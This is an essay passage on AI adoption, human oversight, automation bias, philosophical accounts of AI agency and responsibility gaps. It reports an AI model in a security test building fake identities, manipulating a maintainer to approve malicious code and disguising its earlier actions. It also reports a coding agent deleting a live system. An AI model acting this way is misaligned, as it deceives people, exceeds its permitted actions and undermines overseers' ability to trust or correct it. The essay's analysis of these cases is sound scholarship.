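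Putting a teacher in charge isn't enough either. FutureEd describes a trial in which teachers, not students, received an AI assistant. Their students became less motivated, and students of the weaker teachers scored lower on final exams. The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, suspects that teachers relied on the assistant too much. Overall, the evidence suggests that an AI tutor's results depend heavily on whether somebody gets students to use it and to keep thinking while they do, and that a more capable model won't automatically make this happen.

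### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between better AI methods, products built with them, people's use of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. Methods can improve very fast, while reorganising work takes decades. Electric motors, for instance, brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took about 40 years. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, caution and regulation slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have effects as large as electricity's, but at a pace set mainly by people and institutions.

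They also noted that people used AI lightly. According to a survey they cited, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The Tennessee trial showed a similar gap between trying a tool and relying on it.

The history of driverless cars fits their view quite well. Google began its project in 2009, and by 2025 the world's commercial robotaxi fleet had reached only about 8,000 vehicles, in roughly 20 cities. But Salvador, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that the fleet more than doubled that year, so adoption may not stay slow over the next five years.

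The strongest evidence against the argument comes from AI companies. Anthropic, for example, has estimated how quickly the share of its research led by Claude has grown. An AI developer can adopt its own model without waiting for a regulator, a supplier or a sceptical customer. If this makes the next model better, adoption in one small industry could speed up progress for everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that schools and hospitals still have to adopt better methods. That is true of lessons and surgery, but less true of work done entirely on computers, where an agent can use the software a company already has. Unlike the electric motor, an agent could also help a company reorganise its work around the new technology.

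Some results also have effects without any adoption. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affected other theorists' papers, whether or not those theorists had ever used AI.

The need for adoption therefore seems to delay AI's effects, but by widely varying amounts. The delay is long where people must change their habits or trust a system with somebody's safety, and short where a developer can put a model to work on the day it finishes training. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that adoption will take decades looks much less reliable for software and mathematics than for schools.

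### When people and AI decide together

Organisations often keep a person involved in work done with AI because they expect the two together to do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this expectation in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but it did better than people working alone.

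The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task seem better at judging when to trust the AI. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work.

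A little algebra shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *w* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly changes, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Then

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

and the team beats the AI only if *w* < *r*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

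Suppose physicians reviewed the AI's answers to the hard cases and corrected 36% of its mistakes. That rate is generous, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average. The physicians and the AI together would beat the AI alone only if the physicians changed fewer than 7% of its right answers. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the limit would be 0.7%.

The published comparison undermines the assumption that a physician's final decision always makes a diagnosis safer. It doesn't show that hospitals should remove physicians. Real patients may be too confused or frightened to answer every question as clearly as a simulated patient does, and they may be unwilling to have a test. The comparison also leaves out examining and treating patients.

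The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and newer studies have mostly had similar results when the AI only gives advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that gave medical scenarios to nearly 1,300 members of the public. Three models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they received the full scenario, but people using those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a group without them. Many users left out information that the model needed.

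Dividing work between people and AI can succeed where having AI advise people fails. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with over 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) used AI to decide whether each scan needed one radiologist or two, and to mark suspicious areas. This found 29% more cancers than the usual two readers and cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on it, but it does show that people and AI can outperform people alone when human attention is matched to each scan's risk.

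### Why supervisors miss mistakes

When a system is usually right, its supervisor may rely on it instead of checking for themselves, a tendency called automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) identified two forms of this bias in a simulated flight task. People with a mostly reliable aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People with no aid did better on the monitoring task.

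Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A hospital that relied on inexperienced radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes would have very little protection.

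*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and found that most assume people can do this more reliably than they can. Such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews it. The official also becomes a convenient person to blame. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify an algorithm and show by experiment that the planned oversight works before using it, and would let the public review the agency's case.

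Imperfect oversight is sometimes better than none, since even the inexperienced radiologists caught a fifth of the wrong suggestions. But a weak reviewer makes people less safe if the organisation would otherwise have tested the system more carefully or decided against using it.

### What real control needs

Suppose the shop in the boots example hires a supervisor to approve every refusal before the assistant sends it. Whether the supervisor controls anything depends on practical details.

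If the assistant produces 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, the supervisor has 72 seconds for each. That is enough to read the reply but probably not to check the order date, find the current policy and look for exceptions. The shop could have the supervisor check fewer refusals thoroughly, but the rest would go out unchecked.

The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the assistant. If the screen displays only "purchased 38 days ago, window closed after 30 days", the refusal looks right, but putting the policy page beside that message makes the error obvious. The school bus case had a related weakness, because the car acted on one agent's answer to a yes-or-no question. Investigators later had video from the bus, but it could not help the agent at the time.

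Skill is harder to maintain. Someone who has never handled returns may not know that the shop extends its returns deadline at Christmas. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even an expert can lose a skill by seldom using it. Automation takes over the easy cases, which gave people practice, and leaves them with the hard ones. Wong reports that Pony.ai gives new operators about a month of training and then roughly six months under an experienced colleague. Operators then have to retain those skills with less practice as the cars request help less often.

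Finally, the supervisor must be able to overrule the assistant. A "reject" button isn't enough if the shop counts each rejection against the supervisor's productivity, or requires a written explanation for overruling the assistant but not for agreeing with it. The supervisor should also be able to stop the assistant after noticing the same error ten times. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add that overseers need suitable intentions. A supervisor whose bonus depends on keeping refunds low may have enough time and information and still let the assistant wrongly refuse refunds.

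An organisation can test whether its supervisors catch mistakes. Airport scanners sometimes insert images of fake weapons into real luggage scans to see whether staff notice. The shop could likewise add 50 wrong refusals to a month's work and count how many the supervisor stops. If the supervisor stops only five, the shop has hardly any human control, even with a person in the process. Some laws now require oversight of certain AI systems, and a test like this would help show whether an appointed supervisor actually provides it.

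### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the person who was supposed to provide it is easy to find. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

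One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. The pilots did make mistakes, but automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them at an unusually difficult moment. Explaining the crash only as pilot error leaves out what the airline and the aircraft's designers could have changed.

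The school bus incident could easily be blamed on one agent in the same way. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings, since the NTSB had not determined the cause. The agent did give a wrong answer, but Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin several times before, and the company had issued a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. One agent's error would not explain this pattern, and retraining that agent would not fix it. Waymo decided to let a single "No" from an agent send a stopped car past a bus, and it could change that decision.

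Elish warns about who tends to get blamed, but that doesn't clear every operator. An agent who answered without looking at the screen would deserve some of the blame. Operators don't always bear all of it, either. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had been using its driver-assistance software.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In war, a reviewer's mistake can kill people within minutes. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, a strike hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system for finding and selecting targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released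 the findings of its investigation.

The explanations so far come from the press. Reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Both companies have an interest in the answer, as do officials who might prefer to blame software.

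We can't tell how much control anyone had just from the fact that a human made the final decision. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that pace alone proves little, because many people can work at once and military staff may have studied some targets for months. A fresh half-hour review of each target would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Investigators would need to establish how many reviewers there were and how long they spent on the target in question.

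Responsibility would also fall on different people depending on which of the reported causes is correct. If an old database listed the school as a military site and the reviewer saw nothing newer, the reviewer lacked information, and much of the responsibility would lie with those who maintained the database or allowed strikes based on it. If somebody warned that the building was a school and a commander went ahead, information was available and the commander had the power to refuse but did not use it. If officers had learned to approve whatever Maven proposed because the schedule left no time to check, much of the responsibility would lie with those who set the schedule.

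Blaming the officer who gave the final approval would fit Elish's pattern if that officer had only seconds and an outdated image. But a commander who had ignored a warning could also shift blame to the software by saying "The AI chose the target", and that claim would be harder to disprove while the records stay secret. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know how old the images were, how long the review took, what warnings were given and to whom, and how often reviewers had rejected a target that Maven proposed.

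## Whether a system made and steered by people can be an agent

"The AI chose the target" is a claim about agency as well as blame. A falling rock can kill someone, but it doesn't choose to. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* explains that actions are things agents do, and that not everything a thing does counts as an action. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes actions from other behaviour, so an AI system may be an agent on one account and a mere mechanism on another.

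### Acting for reasons

On the traditional account, an action needs an intention. Fourie traces the modern version to Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in 1957 that we act intentionally when our reasons for acting can answer the question "Why?" Donald Davidson added that a reason combines a belief with a favourable attitude, such as a desire, and that it causes the action as well as making sense of it. If an employee refuses to refund the boots because she wants to follow the shop's rules and believes that returns close after 30 days, the refusal is her action, even if the belief is false.

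The refund assistant can also answer "Why?" by saying that the window closed after 30 days. On Davidson's account, it matters whether this reason caused the refusal. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) cites research in which models wrote plausible reasoning for conclusions that came from something else, such as how the question was framed in the prompt. But people sometimes misreport their reasons too, so misreporting can't rule out agency on its own.

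It is harder to say whether a model has beliefs and desires at all. According to *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*, many philosophers of mind have traditionally held that only individual humans have the mental states that agency requires. If they are right, no AI system, company or government is an agent.

### Agency without a human mind

Functionalists think something counts as a belief or a goal because of the job it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. List (2021) holds that firms, courts and states can be goal-directed agents distinct from their members. On this account, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A shop's stock records can represent how things are, its sales targets can serve as goals, and its staff can act on both.

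*Instrumental Robots* applies the same conditions to a system that plays the board game Go. Some of the system's internal states change with the position on the board, others direct it towards winning, and it chooses its moves based on both. The paper concludes that current AI systems are agents, and stresses that the conditions are easy to meet. The refund assistant probably meets them too, since it keeps track of the purchase date, works towards settling the request and can issue a refund.

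One objection is that talk of group agency is only a useful fiction. *Groups as fictional agents* describes views on which a group's supposed beliefs merely reflect those of its members. The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts this for the bond market and the electorate, but argues that some well-organised groups are real agents. Someone could likewise say that the assistant's beliefs are really those of its developer and the shop. That view doesn't fit the boots case very well, because nobody at the shop thought the window was 30 days. Whatever represented the 30-day rule was in the model, even if it came from the writing of thousands of strangers.

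In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed an account of agency that doesn't require an agent to have beliefs or desires. They define an agent as interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without a direct outside trigger) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) add that an agent's behaviour must be directed at goals. They conclude that systems built on large models meet all four conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI.

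Adaptability is the condition the assistant may not meet. Its weights are the same for every customer, so its underlying rules don't change. Wissuchek and Zschech count further training as adaptation, but in that case the developer changes the rules. An assistant that keeps notes on past cases and consults them comes closer to adapting by itself.

### Living systems

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think that Floridi's account makes agency too easy. If I reach for a bicycle, I act, but if the wind pushes me towards it, something merely happens to me. They belong to a tradition that explains agency through the way living things maintain themselves, and they require three conditions, all of which a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets:

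- **Individuality:** the bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the bacterium regulates its own movement, so it is the source of what it does. A hospital patient whom a nurse turns over may benefit from the movement, but isn't its source.

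Language models fail the first two conditions, because people keep them running and the training loss that defines success for them comes from outside. They also mostly fall short of the third, because they mostly react to prompts, although Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a scaffold partly meets this condition by letting a model's output shape what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not agents, and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

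Some of their evidence is out of date. They say models never realise their mistakes unless prompted, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to recheck its own work without being shown how. They could answer that correcting an error by someone else's standard is different from having something at stake. That distinction applies to the refund assistant, which is no worse off if it refuses every customer.

It is less clear that agency should depend on having something at stake. Under this account, a bacterium is an agent, but a system that plans and carries out days of mathematical research is not. The account identifies a real difference between living things and current machines. But for predicting or limiting what an AI system will do, its ability to plan matters more than whether it maintains itself.

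### Degrees of agency

Other researchers rate systems on several dimensions instead of asking whether or not they are agents. According to Fourie, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes agency by goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The refund assistant might score fairly high on autonomy, since no employee reads its replies, but low on the other three. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents pursued a far more complex goal, but their isolation limited what they could affect.

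*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes examining and adjusting a model's internal representations to measure how rigid the system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then limit agency in particular fields, and insurers could charge more to insure systems with more of it.

Such profiles are practical because people can use them without agreeing on what agency is. Their drawback is that they set no threshold for agency, so a thermostat gets a very low score rather than being ruled out.

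### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a yes-or-no test for agency. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

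0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will try to go left in order to end up on the right. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, however well it stops the water.

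A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

They similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't, because it can no longer change. For example, if the refund command in a simulated shop had a different effect, training would produce a different assistant. This supports the view that much of a system's apparent purpose comes from the people and algorithms that made it.

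By this reasoning, a language model with fixed weights would not be an agent either. However, Kenton and colleagues say that people pass the test because they would usually adapt if suitably informed, for instance in words. A language model can be informed in the same way. If the assistant is told in its prompt that the refund command now charges the customer, it will probably stop using the command. The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 are close to a direct version of the test, because the same action can have different effects in different games. GPT-6.2 Astra mastered them without new weights for each game.

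Whether GPT-6.2 Astra adapts its policy depends on what "policy" means. It adapts if the word means what the system does in a particular game, but not if it means the complete rule that connects all possible inputs to outputs, since the weights could be described as containing one such rule that covers every possible game and never changes. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of the test depends on which variables a researcher includes. I would use the first meaning, because a person's brain over an afternoon could also be described as containing one fixed rule, which would make the test hard for people to pass too. Under the first meaning, a model that answers one prompt and gets no information about the result fails the test, while the same model can pass in a scaffold that reports what its actions did.

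The test can also identify what a system is aiming at. The assistant would almost certainly have refused the boots refund even if refusing saved the shop nothing, because it refused on the expectation of a 30-day limit. Saving money was an effect of the refusal but not its aim. If an assistant refused only when its prompt mentioned a target for low refunds, that would suggest it was aiming to keep refunds low.

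### Goals that come from other people

Many critics think such tests are irrelevant because people give AI systems their goals. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that an AI system is a complex tool and not an agent, because an agent must have its own intentions and an AI system gets its purposes from outside. Rehak adds that these systems are deterministic, apart from randomness that developers deliberately build in.

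Determinism does little to support the argument. On Davidson's account, reasons cause actions, so something can be fully explained by its causes and still be an action. Rehak also defines agency as including conscious decision and responsibility. Anyone who accepts that definition can deny that the refund assistant is an agent without considering where its goals came from.

A familiar reply to the claim about outside goals is that other people form us too, so if goals from outside ruled out agency, nobody would be an agent. The employee at the returns desk got the shop's policy from her manager and perhaps her wish to be helpful from her parents, but she still acts when she refuses a refund.

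The employee does differ from a model. She can question the policy, weigh it against other things she cares about, or resign, and nobody adjusted her values over thousands of training steps until she behaved as the shop wanted. These differences have more to do with how much control she has over her goals now than with where she got them. Models have a little of this control, since they sometimes refuse instructions, although training also shaped their grounds for refusing.

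Barandiaran and Almendros make a better version of the argument. They say a person's goals fit into a network of interests and habits that the person sustains by living. The assistant has no such network for the shop's goal to fit into. This is a good reason to deny that the goal matters to the assistant, but the assistant could still pursue it.

A system can pursue a goal that somebody else chose. *Interrogating artificial agency* observes that even if artificial agency depends on human agency, artificial agents can still act. Lawyers act when they pursue their clients' aims, and they choose many of the steps themselves. Wissuchek and Zschech describe AI systems that choose steps in a similar way. A system asked to manage a meeting can work out that it needs to schedule the participants, set an agenda, summarise the discussion and follow up.

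Sometimes a system adopts a subgoal that its users would have forbidden. Fourie recounts an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. In a cybersecurity test before its release, Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system achieve its assigned goal.

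Rehak attributes unexpected behaviour in digital systems to complexity, randomness or error, but that describes this incident poorly because each step served the next. Researchers could apply the causal test by repeating the task many times and, in some runs, telling the model that maintainers have no power to approve code. If the fake identities disappeared in those runs, that would be good evidence that the model created them to win approval.

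Fourie goes too far in the other direction by suggesting that nobody can attribute the effects of such goals to human actions. People gave Mythos 5 its task, tools and access to the outside world. But the incident undermines the idea that a system made by people can only carry out their intentions. Today's more capable systems seem to be agents in a limited sense, because they choose how to carry out a task, respond to results and sometimes do things that nobody wanted. They have not chosen their ultimate goals, and there is little evidence that those goals matter to them.

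### Whether an optimising system can follow norms

Sarma sets a higher standard, arguing that a real agent must be able to respond to norms. It must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit justifies crossing them, and to stop when it is about to cross one. For example, a pilot who sees contradictory instrument readings may stop relying on them because continuing would be unacceptable, without first calculating that stopping scores higher.

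Sarma argues that systems trained on human ratings cannot become agents at any scale, for two reasons. First, training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one reward, so if an accurate answer is worth 100 points, the system will give up accuracy whenever doing so brings 101 points of user satisfaction. Second, the system has no way to stop, because it always produces the highest-scoring output.

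The weakest premise is what Sarma calls "constitutive optimization", the claim that maximising an objective completely determines every internal step and every output. That claim confuses training with use. Training adjusts the weights to increase a reward, but the finished assistant normally doesn't calculate a reward when it answers a customer.

Even ideal training with the usual divergence penalty doesn't produce a pure maximiser. In the earlier example, the best possible model opened the policy page in only 36% of its replies, although those replies scored higher.

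Sarma makes a similar distinction to defend the view that humans are agents. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but it produced "adaptation-executors", creatures that follow inherited mechanisms rather than constantly maximising their fitness. Those mechanisms can include an ability to stop at a moral boundary. A trained model also runs on mechanisms that an optimisation process selected. Perhaps none of them amounts to respect for a norm, but Sarma needs evidence about the mechanisms themselves to show that.

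The failures Sarma lists are real. Users can talk models out of their refusals, and the open models that Yao and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers under mild pressure. These are good reasons not to rely on a model's restraint alone. But better training can make such failures less frequent, so they don't prove that models are unable to follow norms.

Sarma also leaves open whether a system could qualify as an agent by adding a part that doesn't optimise. For example, a shop might put a hard limit in the scaffold around the model so that its assistant can never refund more than $200. Sarma regards such filters as a way of managing an instrument from outside. But companies also rely on people outside the sales department, such as auditors and lawyers, to enforce some of their limits, and Sarma allows that an institution could be an agent. It would be odd to judge the company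 as a whole but the AI system only by its model.

### Moral agency, legal agency and active verbs

Even if an AI system is an agent, it may not be a moral or legal one. The table lists the eight kinds of agency in Fourie's typology and how widely Fourie thinks scholars accept each.

| Kind of agency | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who makes a moral choice | Conventional |
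| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that owns property and can sue | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation that others hold responsible for atrocities | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | Joint authors who are liable for libel | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation that others hold morally responsible | Contested |
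| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal or AI system with legal agency | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. It goes beyond legal personhood, which is the capacity to have rights and duties. A small child is a legal person but generally can't make a contract. Neither status requires the inner motives that matter in morality, so a corporation can have both.

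Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but would consider legal agency for very capable systems whose behaviour nobody can adequately trace to a particular human decision. Developers and deployers would remain responsible as well. The typology is useful because it shows that a system can act without being to blame. It doesn't establish a need for new legal agents, because a company can already be held responsible for something that no individual employee decided.

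People who write about AI often describe it as acting but don't hold it responsible. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 366 papers on generative AI in higher education. A program counted how often certain verbs appeared within a few words after a mention of AI, students, teachers or institutions. AI had the most matches, with 447, and 352 of these were verbs of action, such as "create" or "produce".

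Poudyal also sorted the papers by how they presented AI. Those that presented it as a tool used the most action verbs for it, at 119.2 per 100 papers. The rate was 89.1 for papers that presented it as a stand-in for students' work, 87.5 for a conversation partner and 75.4 for infrastructure. According to Poudyal, this is because descriptions of tools tend to list what the tools can do. Sarkar's advice to call AI a tool may therefore do little to stop people from writing as if it acts.

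None of the 447 matches made AI responsible for anything, but this is limited evidence because only four of the 532 matches for people and organisations were about responsibility. Poudyal's separate count of 166 expressions of duty or accountability is more informative. Twelve of them concerned how people should use or restrict AI, and none made an AI system accountable for the consequences. Another 33 did not specify who had the duty.

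## When people are morally responsible for what an AI system does

If AI systems are not moral agents, either people are to blame for the harm these systems cause or nobody is. Some philosophers think that often nobody will be to blame, because the people who make and use these systems can't fully predict or control them.

### What blame requires

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

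The excuse fails if John's ignorance was his own fault, for example if he works at the gym and threw away the instructions unread. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman would still excuse him unless he knew he was doing wrong at some earlier point, such as when he threw the instructions away. Critics object that people could then escape blame by not thinking about right and wrong. A company that never wondered whether it should test its AI product could use the same excuse.

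Philosophers also disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Some think John must have realised that Mary might break her arm, while others think he need only have realised that someone might get hurt. This matters for AI because developers can often foresee the kind of mistake a system will make, but seldom a particular mistake.

People can also have duties to explain a harm, repair it and prevent another, whether or not they deserve blame. If a shop sends the wrong boots because of a labelling error nobody could have noticed, it still owes the customer the right pair.

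### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as intended. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns the house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement because nobody can specify exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs the business a lot of money. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, and because it learns by trial and error, it can't improve without making some mistakes.

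Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning system does, or can foresee it well enough.
3. The system itself can't deserve blame.
4. So when a learning system does harm, nobody deserves blame.

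Sparrow supports premise 2 by comparing programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks it eventually becomes unfair to blame officers for a weapon's choices, because their orders influence those choices but don't determine them.

Sparrow defends premise 3 by arguing that blame makes sense only if punishment does, and that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its body would not be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy. Child soldiers raise a similar problem. They make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but they don't understand enough to deserve punishment.

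Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines and must instead change its moral practice and laws.

The refund assistant fits Matthias's description only partly, because its weights don't change while it works. But Matthias also points out that nobody can look inside a neural network and read what it has learned, and that is still largely true of the assistant.

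### Foreseeing and controlling a risk

The weakest premise is that nobody has enough control or foresight to be responsible. Suppose the shop tries the assistant on 500 past requests, and it wrongly refuses ten of them, or 2%. If the shop expects 3,000 requests a month, the manager can foresee about 60 wrong refusals. The manager can't tell which customers will lose money, but that is no excuse if responsibility requires foreseeing only the kind of harm.

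Matthias dismisses statistics like these because they are "not a guarantee against errors of the machine". That is true, but responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. A driver who speeds past a school can't say which child is in danger, but still deserves blame for the risk. The manager's figures are good enough to decide whether the assistant is ready, and the manager can be held responsible for that decision.

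A similar reply applies to control. Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander did not choose those soldiers, and the same order on another day might have led to a different attack or none. But the drone would have bombed nobody without the order, so the commander controlled whether people in the region faced the risk, though not which of them the drone attacked.

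Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon as if it were an unreliable one. Perhaps it does, but either way the commander chose whether to use it. A better objection is that people who control a risk are to blame only if taking it was unreasonable. If the commander had tested the drone thoroughly and had good reason to use it, the deaths might be nobody's fault.

*The risks of autonomous machines* accepts this result. It argues that no one is to blame for some harms, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly at fault for the rest. On this view, learning systems create no special responsibility gap, since ordinary machines also cause accidents for which no one is to blame. The real problem, according to the paper, is machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable.

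Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, disputes the same premise, arguing that these machines act together with the people who start, supervise and manage what they do, which leaves much less room for responsibility gaps. *Instrumental Robots* agrees that people supervise current AI systems but denies that supervision makes person and system partners in a joint action. The disagreement matters less in the refund case, because the manager is in charge of the assistant whether it is a junior partner or an instrument. Nyholm's reply is weaker where supervision is only nominal, as with the operators Elish calls moral crumple zones.

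### The word "autonomous" as an excuse

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a fault in a service that tracks customers' costs. It decided to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that nobody could have stepped in before the agent finished. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but had never extended that rule to AI agents.

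This is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because people could have foreseen that an agent with permission to delete the system might do so, even without predicting that Kiro would. Amazon was right to look at the permissions, but the engineer was probably not the only person who could have limited them. Whoever was responsible for the approval rule could have extended it to agents.

Medsker and Virmani warn that when companies blame "autonomous behaviour", they draw attention away from people's decisions about training, permissions and deployment. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, similarly worries that military commanders may use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. Belief in a responsibility gap could do harm even if the argument for it fails, because people who expect no blame have less reason to be careful.

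### Duties that do not depend on fault

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that sometimes no human deserves blame for what an AI system does, but argues that someone is still responsible. When a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even if they did nothing wrong. Parents who only told the child off, as a stranger might, would misunderstand what being a parent involves.

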